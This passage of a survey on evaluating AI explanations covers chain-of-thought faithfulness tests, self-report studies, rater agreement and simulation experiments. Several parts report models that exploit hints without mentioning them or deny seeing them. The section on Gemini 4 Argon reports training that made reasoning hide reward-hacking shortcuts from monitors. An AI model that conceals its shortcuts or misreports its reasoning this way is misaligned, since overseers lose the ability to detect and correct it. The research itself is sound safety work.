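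Someone who reads only a model's final answer will usually not find out about the hint. In a rougher count based on keywords, the models mentioned the hint in their reasoning about 87.5% of the time and in their final answers 28.6% of the time. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young interprets the gap as systematic suppression. A simpler explanation is that final answers to multiple-choice questions are often short and leave out most of the reasoning.

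### Omission and falsehood

An explanation can leave out a cause without stating anything false. If a model chose A partly because of a professor's opinion and partly because of a fact about chemistry, an explanation that gives only the chemistry is incomplete but true. If the chemistry had no influence on the answer, the same explanation is false. A hint test gives the explanation the same score in both cases.

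Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that much of what researchers call unfaithfulness is omission of this kind. They ran hint tests on three small language models, and at least 80% of the explanations failed in every setting. They then applied two other checks to the failures. One replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots to see whether the answer changed. By this measure, the reasoning had mattered in more than 20% of the failures in many settings, and in up to 60%. The other trained the model to forget a single reasoning step to see whether its answer changed. For one of the models, at least half of the explanations that could be tested this way contained a step that mattered.

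They also measured how much of a hint's influence passed through the written reasoning. Let x be the question, x_h the question with the hint, c and c_h the reasoning written in each case, and p the probability of the hinted answer. The two effects, averaged over questions, are:

direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 10% with the original question and reasoning. If adding the hint but keeping the original reasoning raises the probability to 30%, the direct effect is 20 percentage points. If using the reasoning written with the hint, but leaving the hint out of the question, raises it to 35%, the indirect effect is 25 points. With the professor hint, the indirect effects on the three small models were all statistically distinguishable from zero, even though the reasoning never mentioned the professor. The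 reasoning therefore helped produce the answers and didn't only justify them afterwards.

This is a good reply to the claim that written reasoning has no effect on the answer, but it does not make the explanation adequate. The hint may have led the model to write a one-sided argument for A, which may then have raised the probability of A. A reader can follow that argument without learning why the model argued for A, so the explanation fails if the reader wants to know whether the professor's opinion mattered.

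Zaman and Srivastava's other argument is that models mention the hint more often if they get more attempts. If c of n sampled explanations mention the hint, the chance that at least one of k randomly chosen samples does so is

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For the professor hint, one model reached nearly 0.9 with 16 attempts, while the other two stayed below 0.5. They take the rise as a sign that single explanations are incomplete. But the measure rises with k whenever a model mentions the hint at least occasionally. If 10 of 100 explanations mention it, faithful@k is 0.10 for one attempt and 0.84 for sixteen, although nine explanations in ten still omit it. The curves stayed nearly flat for hints hidden in metadata or conveyed by black squares beside the answer. Zaman and Srivastava count this difference against the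 idea that the metric merely selects lucky samples, but very low rates of mention would produce the same flat curves. In any case, a user normally sees one explanation rather than sixteen.

Their language-model judge was also poor at recognising mentions of the hint. Only 36% of the explanations it marked as mentioning the hint actually did, and it identified only 31% of all the explanations that mentioned the hint. They therefore repeated the two other checks on explanations that contained no words from the hint, and their conclusions did not change.

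Some explanations are plainly false, not just incomplete. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) refers to earlier work in which reasoning models denied seeing any hint in the question and then used it. Researchers should therefore count such denials separately from omissions.

### The Gemini 4 Argon case

Omission is a serious fault when people read a model's reasoning to catch cheating. Developers often train models by rewarding solutions that pass automatic checks, and a model may find a shortcut that passes the checks without solving the task. Google studied what happens when training also acts directly on the written reasoning. It analysed a small training run that was not part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from the safety report on a new language model, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026):

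| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about shortcuts in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Features of the solutions that indicate shortcuts | Rose by 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Features that indicate shortcuts increased by 26% in the solutions, but someone who judged the run by reading the reasoning would have seen much less talk of shortcuts and concluded that the training was working. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then every 100 at the start became 126, with unmentioned ones increasing from about 11 to 46 and openly discussed ones falling only from about 89 to 80. The 61% fall in suspicious words therefore greatly exaggerated even the fall in openly discussed shortcuts.

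In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, the model discussed shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. Google takes this as evidence that the direct pressure on the reasoning made the model mention shortcuts less. The ground truth is less certain here than in a hint test, because nobody planted the shortcuts and Google had to infer them from the solutions.

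Rewarding models only for their final answers doesn't guarantee that their reasoning will be informative. Young reports that when Chen and colleagues trained models this way, the models learned to exploit hints but mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

### Preferences with known weights

A hint test shows whether a model mentions a cause without being asked. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can report its reasons accurately when asked. It also examines how much weight the model's explanation gives to each of five causes, rather than whether the explanation mentions a cause.

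They invented preferences for 100 characters, each of whom made one type of decision. Macbeth, for example, chose between flats that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. Each attribute received a random weight between −100 and 100, and the character always chose the option with the higher total:

total = w1·o1 + w2·o2 + w3·o3 + w4·o4 + w5·o5

where w1 to w5 are the weights and o1 to o5 are the option's values for the attributes, put on a common scale. Suppose only two attributes matter, with a weight of 80 for ceiling height and −40 for floor area. A flat with values of 0.9 and 0.8 scores 72 − 32 = 40, and one with values of 0.5 and 0.1 scores 40 − 4 = 36, so Macbeth takes the first.

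Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, without ever showing them the weights. They then gave the models 50 new choices per character and calculated from the answers which weights the models were really using. These correlated closely with the intended weights, at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. Finally, in separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they weighted each attribute. The table gives the correlation between the weights the models reported and those they used:

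| Model | Before any fine-tuning | After learning the preferences | After training on accurate reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.01 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Because the weights were random, the models could not use common sense to work out whether Macbeth liked high ceilings, and the first column shows that the original models could not guess. They also could not infer the weights from their own choices, because those choices were in other conversations. For the last column, the researchers trained the models to report the weights of half of the characters and tested them on the other half.

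At a correlation of 0.54, the reported weights account for only about 29% of the variation in the real ones, which is far from a reliable explanation. Even a correlation of 0.75 leaves almost half of the variation unexplained. But people do not do much better, since the highest correlation Plunkett and colleagues found in studies of human decisions was about 0.80. Correlation also ignores the overall size of the weights, so a model that reported exactly half of every real weight would still score 1.

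Training on accurate reports also made the models better at reporting preferences they already had. For 100 new characters, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This test is closer to ordinary use, but the weights were not random, so a model may rely on common sense both when it chooses and when it explains.

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) found signs of this overlap when it replicated the study with models of various sizes. All but the smallest described their choices better than chance before they had learned any new preferences, probably because common sense guided both the choices and the descriptions. Only a model with 32 billion weights accurately reported the random preferences. Its faithfulness score reached 0.83 after light fine-tuning on choices alone.

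*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) calls Plunkett and colleagues' experiment the most carefully controlled positive result on such self-reports, but raises an objection that they also acknowledge. Fine-tuning may have stored a fact such as "Macbeth likes high ceilings" alongside the tendency to choose flats with high ceilings. The model would then retrieve the fact when asked, without examining how it makes the decision. The report would still be accurate, but it could become wrong if something later changed the model's choices without updating the stored fact. Good results on the original test would not rule this out.

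### The self-consistency objection

Parcalabescu and Frank make the broader criticism that hint tests and related checks change the input and compare the resulting answers and explanations without examining the process that produced either. A model could use one process to reach its answer and another to write an explanation that agrees with it. Parcalabescu and Frank therefore say that the tests measure self-consistency, which is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. When they ran several tests on 11 open models and five tasks, the tests gave different results for the same models and data.

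This criticism casts more doubt on good scores than on bad ones. If a hint changes a model's answer and the explanation denies that the hint had any influence, the explanation is wrong however the model produced it. If the explanation only leaves out the hint, it is less clear that it has failed, for the reasons Zaman and Srivastava give.

Hint tests also compare an explanation with the model's behavior, not just with another text. If adding the hint changes the answer, and the change isn't due to chance, then an explanation that says the hint affected the answer is correct on that point. It may be correct by luck if the model tends to mention anything conspicuous in the prompt. Checking explanations from cases where the hint had no effect would expose that habit, but would not reveal the model's internal process.

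Parcalabescu and Frank also object that a model may not recognise a hint as a hint, and so cannot be expected to mention it. This matters for deciding whether the model is being deceptive, but the explanation is no more faithful, because a reader will miss the cause either way.

Their own measure, CC-SHAP, comes closer to examining the model's internal process. It uses Shapley values to estimate how much each part of the input contributes to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two patterns. If "suggested answer" contributes heavily to the answer but hardly at all to the explanation, the score falls. They also present this as a measure of self-consistency. They add that, even with full access to a model, it is unclear how much the processes that produce the answer and the explanation must share for the explanation to count as faithful.

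*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) avoids that question by measuring whether explanations help to predict the model. A second language model sees a question, the first model's answer and an altered version of the question, and predicts what the first model will answer to the altered version. The score is

simulatability gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

If the explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 78%, the gain is 8 percentage points. Any stated reason that affects the model's answers to the altered questions can add to the gain, so the result doesn't depend on a single planted hint. But a gain shows only that the explanation contains useful information about the model, and it may still omit an important cause.

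### Causes that nobody planted

Testing only one kind of hint is also a narrow basis for judging a model's explanations. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, tested on 445 logic puzzles, acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Either figure alone would be misleading. A model that always reported hints might still omit causes that experimenters had not thought to test.

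Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for contradictions in answers to questions without hints. A model may say "yes" when asked whether X is larger than Y, then "yes" again when asked whether Y is larger than X, with a plausible argument each time. At least one answer must be wrong, and a general tendency to say "yes" could explain both better than the stated arguments do. The researchers found such cases even in models trained to reason at length, though those models were generally more faithful than others. The contradiction shows that something is wrong but does not identify the real cause.

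*Would this change your answer?* (2026) changes details of ordinary prompts, rather than planting hints, and observes whether the model's behaviour changes. Details that change the behaviour are causes that can be compared with the explanation. The paper also found cases in which the reasoning contained nothing false but did not let a reader predict what the model then did. Hint tests would miss these cases because they look for one known cause and one expected change of answer.

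## Asking people, or language models in their place, to rate explanations

Researchers can ask people to rate an explanation even when nobody knows what caused the model's output. They don't need a planted cause, a reference answer or a task in which people use the explanation, so ratings take less work than task-based human evaluation.

On a rating scale, people indicate how much they agree with a statement such as "I understand how the AI made this recommendation", typically from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). In a comparison, they choose the better of two explanations or rank several. *CBX-Bench* (Karadag, Oklan and colleagues, 2026) uses comparisons to study image classifiers, because scoring requires each person to decide what deserves a 4 and then apply that standard to very different images. But a comparison gives only a relative result. The winner may still be a poor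 explanation, and a tie may mean that both are good or that neither is.

### A ranking study in detail

*Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025), which is also a chapter of Sun's thesis, describes such a study in unusual detail. A language model reads a claim and two pieces of evidence, then gives a verdict and a level of certainty. An explanation then describes where the uncertainty comes from. The researchers compared explanations from a plain prompt with those from two versions of a new method, CLUE, which first finds passages that agree or conflict and then asks the model to explain them. The second version also steers the model's attention towards those passages.

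Twelve people ranked 120 explanations of 40 claims. Each person received ten claims, so an average of three people ranked the explanations of each claim. They saw the claim, the evidence, the verdict, the certainty and the three explanations, which they ranked from 1 to 3 on five criteria, with ties allowed:

- *Helpfulness*: the explanation helps the reader to evaluate the claim and the fact check.
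- *Coverage*: it includes the important points and misses none.
- *Non-redundancy*: it contains nothing irrelevant or repeated.
- *Consistency*: it does not contradict the claim or the fact check.
- *Overall quality*.

The explanations had neutral labels (A, B and C) and appeared in a new random order for each claim, so participants could not favour a method by its name or position. The researchers told participants to judge the explanations rather than the claims, and to ignore what they already knew about the topic. Everyone completed a practice example, and the researchers removed anyone who failed the two attention checks.

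The paper concludes that people consistently preferred CLUE, but its rankings for overall quality are weak evidence of this. A CLUE explanation came first about 68% of the time and the plain prompt's explanation about 33%. Random rankings would have given 67% and 33%, because two of the three explanations came from CLUE. The average ranks were also very close, at 1.97 for the plain prompt and 1.91 and 1.93 for the two CLUE versions. The evidence is better for non-redundancy, where a CLUE explanation came first 76% of the time and the plain prompt's 25%.

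The participants also disagreed with each other. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 if everyone gives the same ranking and 0 if there is no overall agreement. They calculated it for each criterion on four sets of claims. The 20 values ranged from 0.002 to 0.494, and 16 were below 0.1. The researchers attribute the low agreement to the difficulty of the task and to differences in how people took in the information.

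### How far raters agree

*Generating Commonsense Explanation by Extracting Bridge Concepts from Reasoning Paths* (Ji, Ke and colleagues, 2020) tested models that explain why a statement such as "The school was open for summer" conflicts with common sense. Five annotators compared 100 pairs of explanations, one from the new model and one from an older model, and recorded a win, tie or loss for the new model. Ji and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two people. If three of the five annotators choose "win" and two choose "tie", four of the ten possible pairs of annotators agree. Kappa corrects the average share of agreeing pairs for chance, as it does for two people. It was 0.43 for both how reasonable and how informative the explanations were, and 0.25 for fluency.

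A lower kappa does not always mean that people disagreed more often. Against GPT-2, the strongest of the older models, the new model won 40% of the comparisons on reasonability, lost 27% and tied 33%. On fluency it won 20%, lost 10% and tied 70%. If the published kappas apply to these comparisons, two annotators gave the same answer about 62% of the time on reasonability and 65% on fluency. Fluency has the lower kappa because most answers were ties, so chance would produce 54% agreement, compared with 34% for reasonability. This fits the explanation from Ji and colleagues, who note that GPT-2 already wrote fluently, which left annotators little difference to judge.

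Asking raters about separate criteria can reveal differences that a single score would hide. Saha, Hase and colleagues (2022), in *Are Hard Examples also Harder to Explain?*, had people and the language model GPT-3 explain the right answers to common-sense questions. Three annotators judged each explanation by majority vote, and their agreement was moderate (Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, was 0.4 to 0.6). GPT-3's explanations were as grammatical as the human ones on both easy and hard questions. But on hard questions, the human explanations supported the answer better, with a win rate 40 percentage points higher than GPT-3's.

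### Ratings and real decisions

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether ratings predict how well people decide with an AI system's help. For each of 24 photographs of meals, participants decided whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. A simulated AI answered the same question and was right 75% of the time. Its inductive explanations showed four photographs of meals it had identified as similar, and its deductive explanations listed the main ingredients it had recognised. Every participant who received explanations saw both kinds, one in each half of the session.

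The study had two forms. In the first, a simulation task, 183 people who knew the meals' true fat content predicted the AI's answers. In the second, 102 people made their own decisions about the meals. Of these, 65 received the AI's answers with explanations, 19 received answers alone and 18 had no AI.

| | Inductive (similar meals) | Deductive (ingredients) |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI** | | |
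| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| **Deciding about the meal** | | |
| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People who predicted what the AI would do trusted it more with inductive explanations, though these did not improve their predictions. People who made their own decisions trusted it more with deductive explanations, and 63% of them preferred these overall. Yet they were much worse at rejecting the AI's mistakes when given the explanations they preferred.

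The ratings correctly favored showing explanations, but they did not identify which kind helped people catch errors. People rated the AI as more trustworthy and more helpful when it gave explanations than when it gave only answers, and their decisions improved with explanations, from 68% to 74% correct. Overall accuracy was almost the same with both kinds, at about 74% for inductive and 73% for deductive explanations, because the AI was usually right.

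Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the preferences reversed because the tasks required different amounts of mental effort. People predicting the AI's answers had to study its explanations, so they preferred the kind they found less demanding, while people deciding about a meal could simply accept the AI's answer. In a further study, 11 people made the same meal decisions while thinking aloud, and eight preferred inductive explanations, as in the prediction task. The researchers suspect that talking made them examine the explanations more closely. Both experiments used a single topic and a simulated AI, but the main results were the same when the researchers repeated them.

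### What raters cannot see

Ratings, like informal inspection, cannot show whether a map that highlights the tumour reflects what the network used. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times more when misleading explanations hid the bias than when truthful ones revealed it. For Saha and colleagues, the question of faithfulness did not arise, because GPT-3 was explaining the right answers it had received rather than its own decisions. They say they measured how acceptable the explanations were to people.

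In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026) studied explanations that were partly invented. Their film recommender follows links in a database, for example from a film the user has watched, through its genre, to a new film. A language model turned each recommendation into a short text, and the researchers varied its prompt. One prompt included the actual path that led to the film. Another gave only the film's title, a description of the user as a lay person and the goal of making the system transparent. Without the path or the user's viewing history, the model made up tastes for the user.

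When 216 people rated the explanations on a scale from 1 to 5, those written without these facts had the highest average of the five conditions tested, 3.63, and those based on the real path had the lowest, 3.12. Of the six statements that people rated, they agreed most that the explanation would help them identify wrong recommendations.

People may have been responding to detail rather than to invention, because the path-based explanations were usually a single sentence of about 28 words. They might also notice a false statement about their own viewing habits, but here they were judging recommendations for somebody else. Still, they did not mark explanations down for being invented.

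One would expect raters to favour familiar explanations, which agree with what they already believe. A map that highlights a tumour has this advantage over one that highlights a faint image frequency. The evidence is mixed on whether raters also favour short or simple explanations, which take less effort to read. In Buçinca and colleagues' study, people doing the prediction task preferred the less demanding explanations, but people making decisions did not. In Wardatzky and colleagues' study, longer explanations received higher ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.46, and so did texts that were harder to read. Researchers who compare explanations of different lengths therefore need to check whether length accounts for the result.

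Ratings also cannot establish that people dislike faithful explanations. In the fact-checking study, the CLUE version with the best automatic faithfulness score ranked slightly below the other in overall quality, which the paper describes as a mild trade-off between faithfulness and plausibility. But their average ranks differed by only 0.02, far too little to support that conclusion.

### When impressions are the goal, and whose they are

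For some purposes, researchers need to know what people think of an explanation. A patient gets little from a confusing explanation, however faithful it is, and only the patient can say whether it is confusing. A film service that wants satisfied customers has to ask them whether they are satisfied. Buçinca and colleagues consider ratings of trust and preference valuable, partly because these ratings may predict whether users will pay attention to explanations. They want researchers to use ratings alongside measures of performance.

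A rating of "I understand" measures whether people feel they understand. In the decision task, people felt they understood the AI equally well with both kinds of explanation, but they caught its errors more often with one of them.

Impressions may also differ between cultures. *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research* (Peters and Carman, 2024) draws on psychological studies of how people explain each other's behaviour. Participants from countries such as the United States tended to cite a person's beliefs, attitudes or character, while those from countries such as India, Korea and China more often cited social roles, norms or economic circumstances. For example, one observer may say that a nurse helps a patient because she wants to, and another that she does so because it is her job.

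Most AI explanations resemble the first kind. For example, a learning app may tell a student that it "thinks" an exercise matches the student's level. It could instead say that the exercise suited most other students at that level. Peters and Carman suspect that many people would prefer this version, but acknowledge that nobody has tested this. The studies they cite concern explanations of human behaviour, and people may want different explanations from a machine.

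Peters and Carman reviewed 206 user studies of AI explanations and found only 13 whose researchers showed any awareness that culture might limit their results. Of the 107 studies that reported where their participants came from, 87 had only Western participants. Seventy-five of the 107 drew conclusions about "people", "users" or other groups in general, and 63 of those had tested only Westerners. In a separate review of 220 papers, they found that 88% gave no reason for their choice of sample size.

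A narrow sample is acceptable if researchers limit their conclusions to match. The fact-checking study recruited only native English speakers from six countries, because participants had to understand technical texts, and the paper warns that its findings may not apply more widely.

### Language models as judges

Many researchers now use a large language model (an LLM judge) instead of people to rate explanations. The prompt typically gives the model a role, describes the prediction, presents the explanation, defines the criteria and the scale, and asks for scores with brief reasons in a fixed format. *XAI-Arena* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) had a model take the role of a developer, a data scientist, a manager or an end user and rate methods such as SHAP and LIME on eight scales from 1 to 7. Its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with people's.

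One of the eight scales is faithfulness, but the judge receives only a description of the task, the data and the type of model, along with the prediction and some of the input values. It cannot run the model to see what changes the output, so its score for faithfulness is an impression, like a person's. The prompt in Karadag and colleagues' study has a similar problem, because it lists faithfulness as a criterion but defines it by whether the weights in the explanation look *plausible*.

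Karadag and colleagues examined concept bottleneck models, which first score an image for concepts that people can name, such as the colour of a bird's wings, and then predict the label from those scores. Each explanation lists up to five concepts that contributed most to the prediction. Three people compared each of 900 pairs of explanations, with a tie allowed as an answer. They were unanimous on 31% of the pairs, split two to one on 56%, and gave three different answers on the rest. Two randomly chosen annotators therefore agreed only about half of the time.

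Five small language models then scored each explanation from 1 to 9, and the researchers added up the scores. The table shows how often the higher total matched the explanation that most people preferred:

| Comparisons included | Match with people | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| People preferred one explanation | 70.7% | 50% |
| The same, but only unanimous preferences | 83.3% | 50% |
| People preferred one or called it a tie | 56.9% | 34.9% |

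The second figure probably comes from few images, since all the relevant comparisons for an image had to be unanimous. The researchers also chose this scale and this way of combining scores because they matched the same human answers best, which makes the results look slightly better than they would on new data. When people preferred one explanation, the summed scores matched their preferences more often than any single judge did; the best single judge matched 63.3%. With ties included, the best single judge matched 57.5% of the human answers, slightly more than the summed scores did. One likely reason is that a single judge often gives two explanations the same score, while the sums of five judges' scores are rarely equal.

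The researchers also had the judges compare two explanations side by side, with the same options as people. Swapping the order of the explanations changed between 17% and 33% of the judges' answers, depending on the model. Scoring each explanation separately avoids this problem. In studies with people, researchers usually handle it by randomising the order, as in the fact-checking study.

Wardatzky and colleagues used LLM judges on a much larger scale. They wrote 18 versions of the prompt that generates explanations and applied each to 989 recommendations, which gave nearly 18,000 explanations. Fourteen language models rated all of them on the same six statements, while people rated only 100. The table compares the average ratings for the five conditions that people saw:

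| What the generating model knew or was told, besides the film | People | LLM judges |
|---|---|---|
| Lay reader; aim for transparency | 3.63 | 3.55 |
| Lay reader; viewing history; aim for transparency | 3.57 | 3.54 |
| Lay reader; viewing history | 3.50 | 3.47 |
| Viewing history | 3.49 | 3.58 |
| The recommender's actual path | 3.12 | 2.61 |

The averages are close except in the last row, but individual raters disagreed a lot. Among people who saw the same type of explanation, agreement was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of at most 0.11. Some language models consistently gave higher ratings than others, though they tended to rank the explanations similarly. The model closest to people had a rank correlation with them of 0.41. Some models also gave different answers when the researchers repeated a rating with slightly randomised output, and one gave identical answers only 16% of the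 time.

The judges had the same weaknesses as people, sometimes to a greater degree. They also rated longer texts higher, and they preferred hard-to-read texts more strongly than people did. Only the explanations in the last row used the recommender's real path, and the judges rated them even lower than people did. Wardatzky and colleagues therefore recommend checking facts separately, and suggest using large language models to narrow down a long list of explanations before people rate the best ones.

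How well language models' ratings match people's depends on what they rate. *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (2026) reports rank correlations of about 0.9 for conciseness and comprehensibility. In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026), which studied explanations of software failures, the models matched people well on whether an explanation identified the cause and helped with a repair, but less well on brevity, where people disagreed with each other. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) found at best fair agreement (a kappa of 0.2 to 0.4) between language models and a legal expert, in a comparison that covered only 30 documents.

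*Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) found no statistically significant correlation between the ratings of three judges and those from a user study. The highest correlation was 0.50 (p = 0.10), which implies only about a dozen data points, so the comparison could easily have missed a real relationship. On trustworthiness, two judges agreed closely, but the third's ratings were unrelated to theirs, so the choice of judge could have decided the result.

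The wording of the question can matter as much as the choice of judge. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) studied explanations of refused requests, such as applications for public housing. One family had assets above the limit and also owned a suitable home, either of which was enough for a refusal. A language model correctly explained that the assets were too high, but if the family reduced them and reapplied, it would be refused because of the home.

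Because the rules were explicit, Arunkumar V could calculate whether changing the facts named in an explanation could reverse the decision. When a refusal had several possible reasons, 37% of the explanations that gave at least one complete and correct reason failed this test. LLM judges asked whether the reasons were correct approved nearly every explanation, but a strong judge identified the failures when asked whether acting on the explanation would work.

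## Testing what people can do with an explanation

Instead of asking people what they think of an explanation, researchers can give them a task and count how many answers they get right. A doctor who has a saliency map of an X-ray might have to do one of four things:

- *Forward simulation*: predict whether the network will label a new scan as cancer.
- *Counterfactual simulation*: see the network's answer for one scan, then predict its answer after someone erases the timestamp.
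- *Error detection*: judge whether the network's answer for a scan is right.
- *Assisted decision*: decide whether to order a biopsy, with the network's answer and the map at hand.

A person can do well on one task and badly on another. For example, a doctor who has worked out that the network answers "cancer" whenever it finds a timestamp can predict its output perfectly, but may still be unable to tell which patients are ill.

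### Designing a simulation test

Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed a forward task in which a person sees an input with its explanation and predicts the model's output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, point out that the task is often trivial. LIME, for example, displays a predicted probability, so a person can read the answer from it without understanding anything about the model.

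Counterfactual simulation mostly avoids this problem, because the explanation describes the original input and the question is about an altered one. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) gave 1,000 people both kinds of task, using models simple enough to work through by hand. People were less accurate when a model required more operations, so even a complete description of a model helps only if people can carry out the calculation.

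Hase and Bansal added four safeguards to their own tests:

1. In the forward test, the explained examples and the test questions were different inputs.
2. People first answered the questions after seeing examples without explanations, which gave a baseline.
3. The model was right on half of the inputs and wrong on the other half. Their film-review model was normally right about 81% of the time, so on ordinary data, someone who recognised the true sentiment of every review would predict the model with 81% accuracy while knowing nothing about it.
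4. People had to answer every question. If they could skip some, a method whose explanations covered only a few easy inputs would get an undeservedly high score.

### Hase and Bansal's experiment

They used two datasets. One consisted of excerpts from film reviews, which the model classified as positive or negative. The other contained personal records, from which the model predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They tested five methods:

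| Method | What people saw |
|---|---|
| LIME | Five features with their estimated weights, and the predicted output |
| Anchor | A rule, such as the presence of a certain word, under which the model nearly always gives the same answer |
| Prototype | The most similar example stored in the model, and the features that mattered most for the similarity |
| Decision boundary | A series of small edits that ends with a different answer from the model |
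| Composite | A combination of the other four |

The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Ten of them took part twice, the second time with a new dataset and method. After three exclusions, there were 39 tests and 2,166 answers.

In the forward test, each student studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs. The student then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again. In the counterfactual test, the student saw an input, its true label, the model's prediction and an altered version of the input, and predicted the model's output for the altered version. In the second round, the student also saw explanations of the original predictions.

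The table shows the change in students' accuracy, in percentage points, after they saw explanations. Each dataset column combines both tests, and each test column combines both datasets.

| | Film reviews | Income records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy before explanations** | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
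| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only the two changes in bold were statistically significant. With 20 comparisons and a 5% threshold, we would expect about one significant result even if no explanation had any effect, so the evidence for these two is modest. The estimates are also imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for LIME's gain on income records runs from about 2 to 20 points. For the composite method on film reviews, it runs from about −7 to +15 points, so a large benefit there is still possible.

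Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement in the second round to the explanations. But the students were also answering the same questions again, and in the forward test they had studied the same examples twice. Practice alone could have raised their scores, and measuring that effect would require a group that did both rounds without explanations. Since most of the changes were small, practice probably did not help much.

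Explanations helped students on some questions more than others. The model rated the review "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. LIME gave positive weights to "funny" and "moment", and the altered version kept both words, so students could infer that the answer would stay the same. Of the six students who saw LIME or prototype explanations, five got this right, up from three before seeing them. In another review, Anchor's rule was that the word "bittersweet" makes the answer positive. The altered version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", so the rule no longer applied and did not help students predict the new answer, which was negative.

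The students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for the model's prediction. LIME and the composite method had the highest average ratings on both datasets, although the composite method produced no clear gain on either. The prototype method had the lowest average on income records, at 4.2. Hase and Bansal also checked whether students did better on counterfactual questions when they had rated the explanation higher. For film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points, and the range for income records was almost the same. The data are therefore compatible with no relationship or a weak positive one, and in either case researchers could not rely on ratings to find out which explanations help people predict the model.

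### When a visible formula hides an error

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments, with 3,800 people, that studied prediction, error detection and decisions together. Participants estimated the prices of New York flats with the help of a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed number and adds up the results. The model used either two features (floor area and the number of bathrooms) or eight. Some people saw its formula and others saw only its predictions. For nearly all the flats, the predictions were identical in every group, so any difference between the groups came from how the model was displayed.

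The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about 250 of whom had no model. After a training phase, the others looked at 12 new flats. For each one they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. The last two flats were unusual. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so the two extra bathrooms raised its prediction by $700,000.

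As the researchers had expected, people who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing the model's predictions. But they did not follow those predictions more closely than people who had the eight-feature model without its formula. Following them more closely would have made their estimates more accurate on ordinary flats, where the model's predictions were better than people's estimates. People with a model still did better on these flats than people without one.

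People who saw a formula stayed closer to the inflated prediction for the three-bathroom flat than people who did not. The other unusual flat, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, was real and had a known sale price. People who had a model made larger errors on this flat than people who did not, and seeing a formula made the errors larger still.

A second experiment, with 750 people and prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave much the same results. In the third, 1,000 people estimated the prices of all 12 flats before they learned that there was a model, then revised their estimates after seeing its predictions. This allowed the researchers to calculate how far each person moved towards the model:

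weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first estimates $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and changes their estimate to $1.1 million has a weight of 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. The average weight did not differ significantly between the two-feature model with its formula and the eight-feature model without its formula. This time, people who saw a formula corrected the errors about as well as people who did not.

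Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers in the formula had distracted people from the odd combination of rooms, and that estimating the price first had made them look at the flat. In the fourth experiment, some of the 800 participants saw a warning that a flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The formula again made people worse at correcting the model when there was no warning, but it made no significant difference when there was one. The harm therefore depended partly on how the screen presented the formula, and a short warning removed most of it.

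### Accepting wrong predictions

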